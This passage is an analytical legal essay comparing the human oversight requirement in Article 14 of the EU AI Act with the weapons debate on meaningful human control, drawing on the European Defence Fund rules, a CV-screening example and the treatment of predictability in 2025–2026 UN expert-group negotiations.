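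Dropping "fully" is easier to defend. Not even the engineers who trained a large neural network fully understand it, so the original requirement, applied literally, would have kept many systems off the market. But under the new wording, the provider will usually decide which limitations are "relevant".

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. According to Griesel and Matschak, it accepted most of the amendments that the French and Czech presidencies had drafted. Parliament also proposed that overseers have enough AI literacy, support and authority for the task, and that the design allow a thorough investigation after an incident. It would have waived the stop function where human interference increased the risk. The final Article 14 contains neither the clause on investigations nor the waiver. The demand for competent and well-supported overseers became a duty of the deployer elsewhere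 in the Act. Paragraph 3 of Article 14 kept the idea that oversight should match the risk, the degree of autonomy and the context.

The Digital Omnibus postponed Article 14 and allowed exceptions to it for some products under EU safety law, but did not change its wording. The European Commission's online edition of the Act, consolidated to 27 July 2026, labels each passage that the Omnibus added or amended, and none of those passages is in Article 14.

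### Parliament's resolutions on weapons

The EU's institutions were familiar with the idea of meaningful human control well before they drafted Article 14. On 12 September 2018, the European Parliament voted by 566 to 47, with 73 abstentions, for a common EU position on lethal autonomous weapons. Its *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018) called for that position to ensure meaningful human control over the "critical functions" of weapons, which are selecting and attacking targets.

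A second resolution, dated 20 January 2021, covered both civil and military AI, three months before the Commission proposed the Act. Janes' *New European Parliament report calls for hemming in use of military AI* quotes the resolution's demand that people be able "to exert meaningful control" over AI in defence, so that they can assume responsibility for its use. The member of Parliament who wrote the report behind the resolution said that operators "must be able to correct or disable it in case of unforeseen behaviour". Digital Watch's *European Parliament adopts report on civil and military uses of AI* adds that autonomous weapons would be lawful only if a human could take over command at any time. These demands resemble points (d) and (e) of Article 14(4).

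The resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing, because anyone who thinks about supervising a machine will soon want to be able to correct it and switch it off. Neither resolution was binding. When the Commission presented the Act, it listed Parliament's resolutions on ethics, liability, intellectual property, criminal justice and education as background, but not the one on military AI. Corrêa and colleagues say the legal debate on human oversight began with autonomous weapons and later expanded to civilian systems. That order may be right, but it doesn't show where the drafters of Article 14 found their wording.

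### The Defence Fund clause

One binding EU law does use the phrase "meaningful human control". *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) governs the European Defence Fund, which has about €9.5 billion for joint military research and development from 2021 to 2027. Article 10(6) bars the Fund from paying to develop lethal autonomous weapons that would strike humans "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over the choice of target and the decision to attack. The Fund can still pay for early warning systems and defensive countermeasures.

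*The European Defence Fund* (Turek 2024), a paper for the organisation Article 36, traces how the clause came about. The Commission's proposal referred only in its preamble to weapons designed for lethal strikes "without any human control over the engagement decisions". Parliament added an operative rule against funding weapons "without meaningful human control over the critical functions of selecting and attacking individual targets". The final version narrowed this to strikes against humans and inserted the word "possibility". All 27 member states voted for the regulation, including some that had opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks.

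Turek describes the regulation as the first binding act at international level to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. The description is fair, but the clause is narrow. It restricts only EU funding, so governments can still develop the same weapons with their own money. It also doesn't cover a drone that hunts tanks, because it applies only to strikes on humans. The regulation doesn't define meaningful human control, and its only definition of "control" concerns influence over companies.

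The screening of applications therefore determines what the test requires. Companies first assess the ethics of their own projects. The Commission then screens the proposals with independent experts, examines serious cases in more depth and must reject any proposal it considers ethically unacceptable. Under the guidelines, applicants explain how people "will maintain meaningful control over the most important aspects of the decision-making process". Turek recommends that the fund's officials explain at the international talks on autonomous weapons how they apply the test, since their experience could help the negotiating states.

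The EU adopted the defence regulation on 29 April 2021, eight days after the Commission proposed the AI Act. "Meaningful human control" was therefore available as legal wording when the Commission chose "human oversight" for Article 14. This is some evidence against direct borrowing, but it is not decisive, because Parliament had added the phrase to the defence regulation and the Commission's own proposal for that regulation had not used it.

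Neither law requires anyone to actually exercise human control, which weakens both. A weapon passes the funding test if meaningful human control over it is *possible*, and an AI system satisfies Article 14 if people *can* effectively oversee it. This is most likely because both rules apply before there is any use to examine, one when a company seeks money to develop a weapon and the other before a company sells a product.

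The evidence is better that ideas moved the other way, from civilian AI ethics into defence. The Defence Fund's guidelines on military AI, as Turek summarises them, start with "human agency and oversight", followed by privacy, transparency, fairness, societal well-being and accountability. These correspond to six of the seven headings in the ethics guidelines that a civilian expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019.

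The fund runs until the end of 2027. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would repeal the fund's regulation and set up a European Competitiveness Fund, so the clause would continue to apply only if lawmakers included it in the new rules.

### Ancestors with a paper trail

That group, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, is the best-documented source of Article 14. Kowalczewska notes that the Act's preamble refers to the group's principles and encourages their use in the design of AI. Griesel and Matschak follow the idea through the Commission's papers. The EU's AI strategy of 2018 didn't yet use the term "human oversight", although it wanted people to be able to retrace a system's decisions. The expert group then described oversight in detail, and the Commission adopted its guidelines in a White Paper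 in 2020. The White Paper gave several examples of oversight:

- A person reviews the output before it takes effect.
- The output takes effect at once, and a person can revise it afterwards.
- A person monitors the system in operation and can correct or disable it in real time.
- Designers build in limits, so that the system hands over to a person in certain conditions.

Much of this reappears in Article 14, in one place with similar wording. The 2019 guidelines mention "the decision not to use an AI system in a particular situation" and the ability to override its decisions. Article 14(4)(d) requires that overseers can decide, "in any particular situation, not to use" the system, or override its output. Two groups of drafters are unlikely to have arrived at the same phrase independently, especially when one was advising the other.

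The guidelines are also the closest documented link to the weapons debate. They distinguish between a human in the loop, on the loop and in command, and Baum and Laux note that the first two terms have an especially long history in debates about autonomous weapons. The experts also support Parliament's 2018 resolution on such weapons in a short passage. So they knew the weapons debate, and some of its vocabulary may have reached the Commission through them. But the passage on weapons is in a list of worrying uses of AI, separate from the oversight requirements, and Article 14 doesn't mention loops.

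A second source is data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing". Griesel and Matschak find that the expert group explicitly followed this right. In its Council comments on the Commission's proposal, Belgium (2021) called Article 22 "also important". Parliament's version of Article 14(2) used the GDPR's wording about solely automated decisions, but the final text does not.

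Lawyers usually read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a person *in* the loop, whereas Baum and Laux place the overseer under Article 14 *on* the loop. The EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 stricter in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, which held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. Corrêa and colleagues cite that case, along with a 2022 judgment on airline passenger data, as evidence that the Court connects human intervention with fairness. Both judgments came after the Commission proposed the AI Act, so they cannot have inspired the proposal.

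Product safety law supplied the structure around Article 14. The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 requires manufacturers to design risks out as far as possible, then take protective measures "in relation to risks that cannot be eliminated", and finally inform users and indicate any training they need. Article 9 of the AI Act, on risk management, has the same three steps in the same order, and its wording in the Council of the EU's text of January 2022 includes the same phrase. This is strong evidence that the drafters worked from safety legislation, which isn't surprising for a law that uses the CE marking. That origin also helps explain why Article 14(2) treats human oversight largely as a protection against the risks that remain.

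The only evidence for where two points of Article 14 came from is their resemblance to earlier rules and research. The stop button in (e) resembles the emergency stop on a factory machine, which the same directive requires. The term "automation bias" in (b) comes from 1990s research on pilots and automated cockpit aids, but it had spread to medicine and public administration long before 2021, so the drafters could have picked it up elsewhere.

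Kowalczewska compares the AI Act directly with the weapons talks and attributes their similarities to shared ethical principles, above all that people cannot delegate their responsibility to machines. She also notes that the military debate concentrates on users, especially commanders, while the Act concentrates on providers. Shared principles would explain the similarities between meaningful human control and Article 14 without any borrowing. On present evidence, that explanation, together with some indirect influence through the expert group, is more plausible than direct borrowing.

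### Standards, guidance and tests

A software company that wants to comply with Article 14 needs something more precise than the word "effectively". In EU product law, that detail usually comes from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A product that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirement. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow one has to do more to prove that its product complies.

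*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) names two relevant projects, both unfinished when it was written. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were working on a "Trustworthiness Framework" for AI, and the international bodies ISO and IEC were drafting a standard on human oversight, numbered 42105. An international standard may be useful, but following it does not by itself create a presumption of compliance with EU law. The Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on how to apply the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, but these were also late when the Omnibus postponed the requirements.

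Langer and colleagues discuss two ways of testing compliance. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to check, for example, whether the system has a stop button, whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias, and whether the overseer has had adequate training. Checklists are cheap and familiar from other product rules. But a system can pass every item while its overseers miss most of its errors, and no list can cover all the skills, working hours and interface details that might matter.

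The second way is to run an experiment in which overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice faulty outputs, and whether they intervene and override decisions when they should. For the ranking program, a tester could hide twenty known errors among two hundred ranked applications and count how many the personnel officers find. The tester could then repeat the trial with a different interface to see which interface helps them find more errors.

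Experiments of this kind measure what matters under the law, but they are expensive and require expertise in psychology that small companies rarely have. A result from one workplace may not hold in another, and nobody has settled whether a software update or a change of staff calls for a new trial. Some errors are also hard to count. No system can satisfy all of researchers' definitions of fairness at once, so testers may disagree about whether a ranking was faulty. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, using an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer.

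The choice of method also affects how strict Article 14 is. A checklist can confirm that people have the tools and information for oversight, which fits the word "enabled", but only something like an experiment can show whether they can *effectively* oversee the system. If the standards bodies settle for checklists, the word "effectively" will add little in practice.

Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a provider can always justify its choice afterwards as the best available. Article 9 of the Act partly guards against this by requiring providers to test whether their systems meet the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, using metrics and thresholds defined beforehand. An authority could therefore ask the software house what share of errors it expected officers to catch and whether they did. But the software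 house chooses the threshold itself, and until a standard sets one, the authority will have little to compare it with.

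## Control by design, by context and in use

Control over a machine depends on decisions that different people make at different times. A software company can test how many errors personnel officers catch, but it doesn't employ the officers, set their hours or know which jobs the supermarket chain will advertise next year. Writers on autonomous weapons divide these decisions into those about the machine's design, those about the conditions in which it is used, and those a person makes while it is running. With a ship's missile defence, engineers can make the computer ignore slow aircraft, the captain can keep the system switched off near air routes, and an officer can watch the screen and stop the system.

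### Where the frame comes from

The distinction between design and use comes from the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW). *The human role in LAWS* (Digital Watch, 2018) describes iPRAW as an independent panel that is funded by the German Federal Foreign Office and includes robotics engineers, lawyers and former military personnel. In a 2019 statement to the GGE, iPRAW named situational understanding and options for intervention as the two elements of human control, and called for each in a system's design and in its use. An operator must watch the weapon for malfunctions or hacking, and its surroundings for changes such as civilians arriving or a soldier surrendering. The operator can do this only if engineers have built an interface that shows why the system produced a particular outcome.

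The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2019), a group of scholars, welcomed iPRAW's distinction between control by design and control in use in a statement that Peter Asaro delivered. It linked control by design to weapons law, which determines whether a weapon is lawful at all, and control in use to targeting law, which applies to each attack. A well-designed weapon can therefore be lawful in itself and still be used in an unlawful attack because of its user's decisions.

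In *Focus on Human Control* (2019), iPRAW discusses context as an influence on how people put control into practice, not as a separate category. The panel's statement to the GGE compares two systems that select and engage targets without human intervention. One intercepts incoming munitions, and the other also fires back at their source. Good design and continued supervision may be enough for the interceptor, but before a counterattack someone has to understand the situation at the source, which may be a village, and make a legal judgement about it.

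Context became a category of its own in a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, distinguish three types of control:

- control over the weapon's parameters, such as its types of target, area, duration and fail-safe mechanisms;
- control over the environment, for instance by keeping civilians out of the area;
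- control through human–machine interaction, meaning supervision and the ability to intervene.

Two years later the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2022), described these three types as "now widely considered" to impose practical limits on autonomous weapons.

Boulanin and colleagues distinguish the three types from the stages of design, deployment and use, so one type can appear at several stages. For example, engineers first make it possible to restrict a weapon to an area, and planners then choose the area for a mission. The scheme of design, context and use combines the two classifications. In this scheme, a time limit belongs to design if engineers fix it and to context if a commander sets it, whereas Boulanin and colleagues would call it a weapon parameter in both cases.

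The two groups also differ on what such limits achieve. iPRAW treats predictability as a technical feature of the machine, so in its view confining a weapon in time and space can reduce the harm it does but cannot make the weapon itself more predictable. Boulanin and colleagues focus mainly on the consequences of an attack, which are easier to foresee when the weapon operates for less time and in a smaller area.

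### How much control can come early

People can exercise control at several points, but Boulanin and colleagues argue that an armed force should not do most of it early and leave little for the operator, because human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace measures at the point of use that let people judge a specific attack. The legal reason, according to the ICRC (2026), is that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions presuppose that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack will judge its particular context.

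Boardman and McNeish, researchers at the British defence ministry's science laboratory, point out in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* that an enemy may jam the communication link, that one person may have too many systems to supervise, and that a close-range defence may have to fire faster than anyone can react. In such cases prior control may be the only kind available, and people then have to work out the moral and legal contingencies in advance. According to Reaching Critical Will, the chair of the GGE raised the same problem in 2025 when he asked states whether people may exercise judgement and control indirectly, before a system selects and engages its target.

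For the ship, the two positions are closer than they seem. The captain who switches the system on is at the point of use, and knows the waters, the threat and the air traffic. Boulanin and colleagues accept that a crew facing many missiles cannot supervise each shot, and they would compensate with stricter limits on the weapon and its surroundings. They rule out leaving the judgement to engineers who finished their work years earlier. Dahlmann and Dickow (2019), in *Preventive regulation of autonomous weapon systems*, similarly hold that people can settle some legal questions in the run-up to an attack but must decide others as it happens. A decision the captain made an hour ago is much less reliable near an air route, where an airliner may appear at any moment, than on the open sea, where little is likely to change before the shot.

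### The same three places in the AI Act

The AI Act makes the provider responsible for control by design. Article 9 requires a risk management system, and Article 15 requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and to supply instructions for use. Control by design also includes the oversight measures that the provider builds into the system under Article 14(3)(a).

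No article of the Act deals specifically with control by context. The nearest equivalents are the system's intended purpose and its instructions for use. The instructions must describe, among other things, the system's accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it may cause harm, and the oversight measures. Unlike a captain who imposes a limit on a particular day, a provider describes conditions for all its customers before it knows who they are.

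The deployer is responsible for control in use. Article 26 requires it to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to suitable people and monitor the system. But under Article 14(3)(b), the provider identifies in advance the oversight measures that the deployer will carry out. The provider therefore writes much of the procedure, even though it may never visit the deployer's workplace.

A proposal in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) would give deployers of AI agents a larger part in setting the context. These agents carry out long series of actions without asking permission for each. The paper's example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she reviewed every action, she would gain nothing by delegating, and if she looked only at overall patterns, she would miss what matters to her.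 The paper proposes that she set rules and constraints beforehand, along with the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back to her, then inspect the logs and revise the rules. It distinguishes this from design reviews and audits, because the person using the agent does it for a particular task, and argues that it can count as oversight under Article 14. Like the captain, the research leader sets the terms shortly before the machine acts and knows the situation it will act in.

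### A missile defence and a hiring program

In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) describes Phalanx, a gun system for ships, as a missile defence that can fire without human input. The table compares such a system with the supermarket chain's program for screening CVs.

| Place of control | Ship's missile defence | CV-screening program |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The manufacturer's engineers and the navy's buyers, years before use. They know the sensors and the test results, but not the waters or the traffic on the day. | The software house, before sale. It knows its data and test results, but not the chain's vacancies or applicants. |
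| Context | The captain, hours or minutes before use, within the navy's standing orders. The captain knows the threat, the position and the air traffic. | The software house defines the intended purpose before sale. The chain then decides for which vacancies to use the program, and knows the jobs. |
| Use | The officer on watch, within seconds. The officer sees tracks on a screen, not the objects themselves. | The personnel officer, over days. The officer can read every CV and telephone the applicant. |

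The personnel officer could exercise far more control in use than the naval officer, who has a radar picture and only seconds to act on it. Most of the control on the ship therefore has to come earlier, because the missile leaves no time. The personnel officer is short of time because the chain chose to buy the program so that staff would not have to read four hundred applications.

Another difference is that on the ship, the captain sets the context last and knows most about the day's conditions, while the software house sets the outer limits of the hiring program's context first and knows least about the individual case. The chain can decide not to use the program for a vacancy that seems unsuitable, but it relies on the instructions to know which vacancies those are. If the software house tested the program only on applications for cashier jobs but wrote "retail staff" in the manual, a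 store manager has no reason to suspect that the program is bad at ranking butchers.

The crew will usually learn quickly if the system misses a missile or fires at the wrong object, but the chain never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job. The program can therefore make the same mistake for years without anyone noticing, which makes the provider's tests and the officer's sampling of rejected applications all the more important.

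### One state or two companies

The same state usually buys a weapon, tests it, trains the crew, sets the rules for its use and commands the people who fire it. The December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS treated these tasks as connected. It required those who design, develop and use autonomous weapons to take its prohibitions and measures into account. The group also wanted responsibility considered "across the entire life cycle of the weapon system". The September 2026 report no longer refers to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch, so this part of the political text is now weaker. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions still covers both development and use. It requires its parties to check the legality of a new weapon when they study, develop, acquire or adopt it, and makes them responsible for what their armed forces do.

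Even when a single state is responsible for a weapon, knowledge about the weapon may not reach the people who need it. Private firms build most weapons, often abroad, and an engineer who knows of a defect may never tell the navy. But the state answers for both its procurement office and its fleet, so it cannot use the division between them as a defence. It can also write its needs into the contract. Boardman and McNeish count specifying requirements as a means of control, since a navy that wants its officers to have a usable override has to ask for one before anyone builds the system.

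The AI Act divides these tasks between companies that may have no contact beyond a sale. The chain buys a finished product, and the instruction manual is the main link between the people who know the program and the people who know the office. If the manual is adequate and the chain follows it, both companies may have met their obligations even though nobody has checked whether oversight works in that office.

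Having a single responsible party also has a disadvantage, because the state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a market surveillance authority can examine the software house, and each company has some reason to complain about the other.

### What can fall between the two

The software house might leave out a warning about unusual applications and instead use the manual to tell the deployer to reread every tenth rejected application. Article 14(3) allows this, but Article 9 makes it harder to justify because it puts technically feasible design measures before information for the deployer. An authority could therefore ask why the software house left out the warning.

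However, Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or adequate technical information. The provider can hardly ensure through design that personnel officers at a particular chain have enough time to reread applications. It can mention the problem in the manual, after which the risk is mostly the chain's concern.

The chain then has considerable freedom, because Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when it implements the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. Suppose 400 people apply and the program rejects 360 of them. The officer has to reread 36 applications, which would take three hours at five minutes each, but the chain allows only half an hour, or fifty seconds per application. The chain has still carried out the measure in the manual, but the officer will probably find very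 little.

Article 26(3) lets the chain decide how to carry out the rereading, but not whether to do it. The case is harder if the manual specifies five minutes per application. The chain could argue that working time is a matter of its own resources, while an authority could reply that rereading at a glance is not the measure the provider described. The authority's reading seems better, since otherwise a deployer could implement any measure in name only, but no court has yet had to decide.

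Staffing is part of control in the weapons literature, not just a matter of internal organisation. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to run unmanned vehicles safely:

N<sub>h</sub> = N<sub>v</sub> + N<sub>p</sub> + 1

Here N<sub>h</sub> is the number of people, N<sub>v</sub> the number of vehicles and N<sub>p</sub> the number of payloads they carry, and the extra person is a safety officer. One vehicle with one payload needs three people. A smaller team may miss errors, and coordination suffers if the team is too large. The formula was made for robots in the field and does not apply directly to a personnel office, but it shows that a supplier can state how many staff a system needs.

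The software house has little commercial reason to provide such a number, because a program that requires three hours of rereading per batch is harder to sell than one that requires half an hour. The chain would prefer the cheaper version, and the applicants, who would benefit from the three hours, have no part in the sale.

### The case for the split

Defenders of the Act can reply that it gives each duty to the party able to perform it. The software house could not supervise personnel officers in a thousand companies if the provider alone were responsible, nor could the supermarket chain audit and redesign a ranking program if the whole duty fell on the deployer. Writers on weapons don't object to distributed control as such, either. Boulanin and colleagues expect several people to share the supervision of a weapon, and want the distribution of roles to strengthen control over it, not weaken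 it.

The Act also requires the provider to collect and analyse information about how the program performs in use after the sale. Article 26(5) requires the chain to inform the provider and the authority and to suspend use if it has reason to think that the program may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. This duty helps when somebody notices a fault, but an officer with fifty seconds per application is unlikely to notice many.

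The reply works for duties that one party can perform alone, such as testing accuracy or choosing competent staff. It is weaker where effective oversight depends on combining facts that the two companies hold separately. How long an officer needs to spot an error depends on the interface, which the software house knows, and on the vacancies and workload, which the chain knows. In the model of Boulanin and colleagues, the right mix of controls depends on how the weapon, the environment and the user interact, and a commander has to consider all three together. The Act gives nobody quite this task for the hiring program. Article 27 comes close, because it requires public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that assess creditworthiness, to describe how they will implement oversight before they first use a system, but it does not cover an ordinary supermarket chain. The problem is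 smaller for a public authority that builds its own system, because it is both provider and deployer and can get both sets of facts from its own staff.

Providers could narrow the gap without a change in the law. A software house that has tested its program with real overseers knows how much time they had and how many applications they handled in a shift. It could state those conditions in the manual as part of the oversight measure. The chain would have to meet them or explain why its officers can manage with less, and an authority would have a figure to compare with the fifty seconds.

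## Predictability

Predictability is how far those responsible can anticipate what a system will do, and with what effects, in the circumstances of use. It partly determines how many minutes an officer needs for each application. If the program fails only on applicants who trained abroad, the officer can read their applications carefully and skim the rest, but if it may fail on anyone, the officer has to read every application carefully.

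A predictable system can still perform badly. A clock that is always ten minutes slow is inaccurate, but anyone who knows this can work out the correct time. The clock is also reliable, meaning that it keeps working in the same way. Explainability concerns the reasons for an output, and an explanation may come too late to help. An engineer may be able to explain afterwards why a ship's computer misidentified an airliner as a missile, even though nobody predicted the error. A sailor who has worked with the system for years may foresee many of its mistakes without being able to explain any of them.

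Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a study for UNIDIR, separates technical from operational predictability. A system is technically predictable if it performs in use as it did in testing. It is operationally predictable if people can anticipate its individual actions in a real setting, which also depends on the surroundings and on what the system encounters there. An anti-personnel mine has high technical predictability but low operational predictability. It explodes when someone steps on it, as it did in testing, but the soldier who lays it cannot know whether that person will be an enemy or, years later, a farmer. An autonomous weapon can also have low operational predictability. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), its operator may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where.

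### Why a commander has to foresee the effects

Proportionality requires an attacker to compare the expected civilian harm with the expected military advantage, and a commander who can predict neither cannot make that comparison. Distinction also requires prediction when the weapon chooses its own targets, because the commander has to know beforehand whether it will strike only armoured vehicles or sometimes civilian buses too. The other criteria of control depend on predictability as well. Nobody can train an operator to recognise failures that the engineers don't know about, and a time limit reduces the danger only if someone can estimate what the weapon will do within it.

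The law seems to require predictability without using the word. In the automatic transcripts of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the British delegate cited Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires judgements about expected effects. The ICRC's delegate went further, arguing that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, though not necessarily the weapon directly, and so to be able to "anticipate, direct and limit" those effects. According to Reaching Critical Will, Austria told the United States in 2025 that existing rules on precautions connect control with predictability.

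The forecast doesn't have to be perfect. Singapore's delegate pointed out that the legal standard is forward-looking and that, under the ICRC's own commentaries, a weapon is assessed by its normal, intended or expected use. Canada suggested writing "reasonably" before "anticipated". Some such allowance is necessary even for artillery, because gunners cannot predict where any one shell will land. They do know the radius within which half of their shells land, and can use it to estimate the risk to a house 300 metres from the target. It is harder to allow for a weapon that mistakes one kind of object for another, because the error may send it to a different place altogether.

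Forecasts also go out of date. Norway objected to a draft sentence that seemed to treat a judgement made before activation as sufficient. It argued that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I also requires constant care, and therefore a new assessment when circumstances change.

Since 2021, the ICRC has sought a ban on unpredictable weapons that would cover both their design and their use. The corresponding rule in the December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS, on effects that cannot be "anticipated and limited", is narrower because it covers only use. It also takes its standard from existing law, so a government that thinks IHL requires little foresight will think the rule requires little as well. The rule is broader than the ICRC's ban in one respect, because the word "limited" extends it to a weapon whose effects are easy to foresee but impossible to contain, such as one that is certain to strike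 every vehicle in a city.

### Paragraph 39(c)

The December text did not contain the word "predictability". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, some participants in the talks before the March 2026 session pointed out that the group's previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. One delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems outright.

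The draft report of July 2026 restored the language in paragraph 39(c), alongside an explainability requirement, but called only for weapons to be "adequately" predictable and reliable. According to a second United Nations transcript, the British delegate explained that engineers generally use "traceable" to mean that one can reconstruct how an AI system arrived at its output, including the history of its data, rather than that investigators can trace an attack back to a responsible person. The ICRC considered paragraph 39(c) essential. In its view, that paragraph and the ban on unforeseeable effects, by then paragraph 32, together put into practice the existing prohibition of indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

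A further United Nations transcript shows that the chair then removed "adequate" from the paragraph, which some delegations found ambiguous, and extended the predictability requirement to cover the weapon's effects as well as its operation. Both changes made the requirement stricter, at least as written. No weapon is completely predictable, so a government that took the new sentence literally could have fielded almost no weapons.

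According to the United Nations transcript of that debate, several governments wanted the qualifier restored. Australia, Singapore and Japan asked for "adequately" or "sufficiently", and Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates was among those still asking what standard the paragraph set. The United Kingdom wanted "sufficiently predictable" and also wanted to replace "traceable" with a reference to explainability alone. Mexico, Spain, Peru and Panama defended the terms. Ukraine called the paragraph "ordinary common sense", arguing that anyone who uses such a weapon responsibly must want it to be predictable and reliable.

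Other delegations objected that these concepts have no basis in IHL. Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, answered that predictability, though not a separate requirement of IHL, is an "implicit operational necessity", because the rules on precautions and proportionality depend on an attacker being able to foresee effects. It conceded that nobody was certain what the four terms meant. It therefore recommended putting their substance into other paragraphs, where much of it already was, so that it would remain if this paragraph were deleted. For example, the ban in paragraph 32 covered predictability, and the requirements on testing covered part of reliability. For traceability, Utrecht proposed a new sentence under which states would keep operational logs.

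On the morning of Thursday 3 September, the chair circulated a revision that still contained the disputed terms. According to the United Nations transcript, he acknowledged that some delegations did not regard them as agreed terms of IHL, but said they mattered greatly to many others. He said he had added an explanation of what each term required in this context. The group adopted its report the following night without the four terms that Human Rights Watch found missing, so it must have removed them in less than two days.

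### What remains in the weapons text

Two provisions on foresight seem to have survived. One requires that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects. The chair had softened this on 3 September, changing the wording so that states would need to ensure only that the effects *can be* understood, not that they *are*, because, he said, understanding is difficult to ensure.

The other is probably the ban in paragraph 32. A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate included paragraph 32 in a list of the paragraphs that contained the word "must", according to the United Nations transcript. She did not quote it, so its final wording may differ from the July wording. She also stated that Türkiye reads every "must" in the text as restating duties each state already has, and that Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, the treaty that contains Article 57. On this reading,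 two states could accept the same ban but be required to exercise different degrees of foresight.

Both surviving provisions concern a weapon's effects, whereas the deleted paragraph also concerned how the weapon itself behaves. A navy testing an erratic weapon in an empty stretch of sea could still foresee its effects, since there is nothing there to hit. Near an air route, the commander could foresee the effects only by knowing how the weapon behaves. The difference between the provisions is small in that setting, because a strict reading of paragraph 32 would require nearly everything that paragraph 39(c) spelled out.

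But paragraph 39(c) would have directed states to build that knowledge into the weapon well before a commander needed it. Without that paragraph, a commander may discover only when the system is needed that nobody knows how it treats descending airliners, and must then either keep it switched off or guess what it will do. Legal reviews of new weapons remain in the text and could reveal the problem earlier, if the reviewers ask how the system behaves in such cases.

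### Predictability in the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act does not mention predictability. Parts of the idea are in other articles, mostly as duties of the provider.

Article 15 comes closest to requiring predictability. It sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and obliges the provider to design a high-risk system to "perform consistently in those respects" throughout its life. This is roughly what Holland Michel calls technical predictability. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metric used to measure it. A robust system withstands, as far as possible, errors and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings. For example, a program that ranks job applicants could misread dates written in the American order and find a gap of several months that never existed. A robust program would request a correction or set the CV aside.

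The same article covers systems that continue to learn after the sale. Suppose the ranking program marks down applicants who have taken a career break, and the personnel officers interview only those near the top of the list. The program then learns from the officers' choices that the chain never hires people with career breaks, and marks them down further the next year. The Act calls this a feedback loop and requires the provider to eliminate the risk or reduce it as far as possible. Feedback loops matter for predictability because they gradually change the system after the provider has tested it.

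The rules on substantial modification cover larger changes. A system needs a new conformity assessment if someone changes it after the sale in a way that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and the change affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The weapons text has a similar provision, which in the December version called for states to review any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Delegates later argued about the word "significant", and the chair replaced it with "material", which the United Kingdom had recommended as the more familiar standard in legal reviews.

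The Act makes an exception for changes the provider determined in advance and documented in that assessment, including changes a system makes to itself by learning. Israel wanted something similar for weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, it objected to the measure against weapons that change their own mission parameters, because lawful updates may take place within predefined limits without human involvement at the time. Such exceptions are sensible if the limits are tight. A program that may adjust the weight of work experience by 5 per cent stays close to the version the provider tested, but one that may learn whatever improves its score does not, even if the documentation permits it.

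The Act refers to foreseeability most openly in Articles 9 and 13. Article 9 requires the provider to identify "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" and to assess those that may arise from foreseeable misuse. Article 13 sets a similar limit on the warnings it requires in the instructions. Under paragraph 32 of the weapons text as it stood in July, a state may not use a weapon if it cannot foresee the effects as IHL requires. Under Articles 9 and 13, by contrast, a risk that nobody can reasonably foresee falls outside the provider's analysis and the instructions. A system that is harder to predict may therefore have a shorter list of foreseeable risks.

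Because the Act covers "reasonably" foreseeable risks, a provider cannot plead ignorance of risks that ordinary testing would have revealed. It must also add risks that come to light after the sale. Article 15 applies to errors whether or not anyone foresaw them. Still, nothing in the Act requires a provider to withhold a system whose behaviour is too hard to predict. The closest provision is Article 9, which requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, and the provider is the first to judge whether it is.

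The expert group's 2019 guidelines are a much more likely source for Article 15 than the weapons debate. They already had a section on technical robustness and safety that covered accuracy and reliability and said AI systems should behave as intended.

### Two systems with the same accuracy

Article 15 makes accuracy the main measure of a system's quality, so it matters whether a good accuracy figure can do the work of predictability. Suppose two ranking programs each misjudge 5 of every 100 applicants. One errs at random. The other makes all its errors among 10 applicants whom anyone can pick out in advance, say those who trained abroad. Its overall error rate is the sum of its rates in the two groups, each multiplied by the size of the group:

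0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.05

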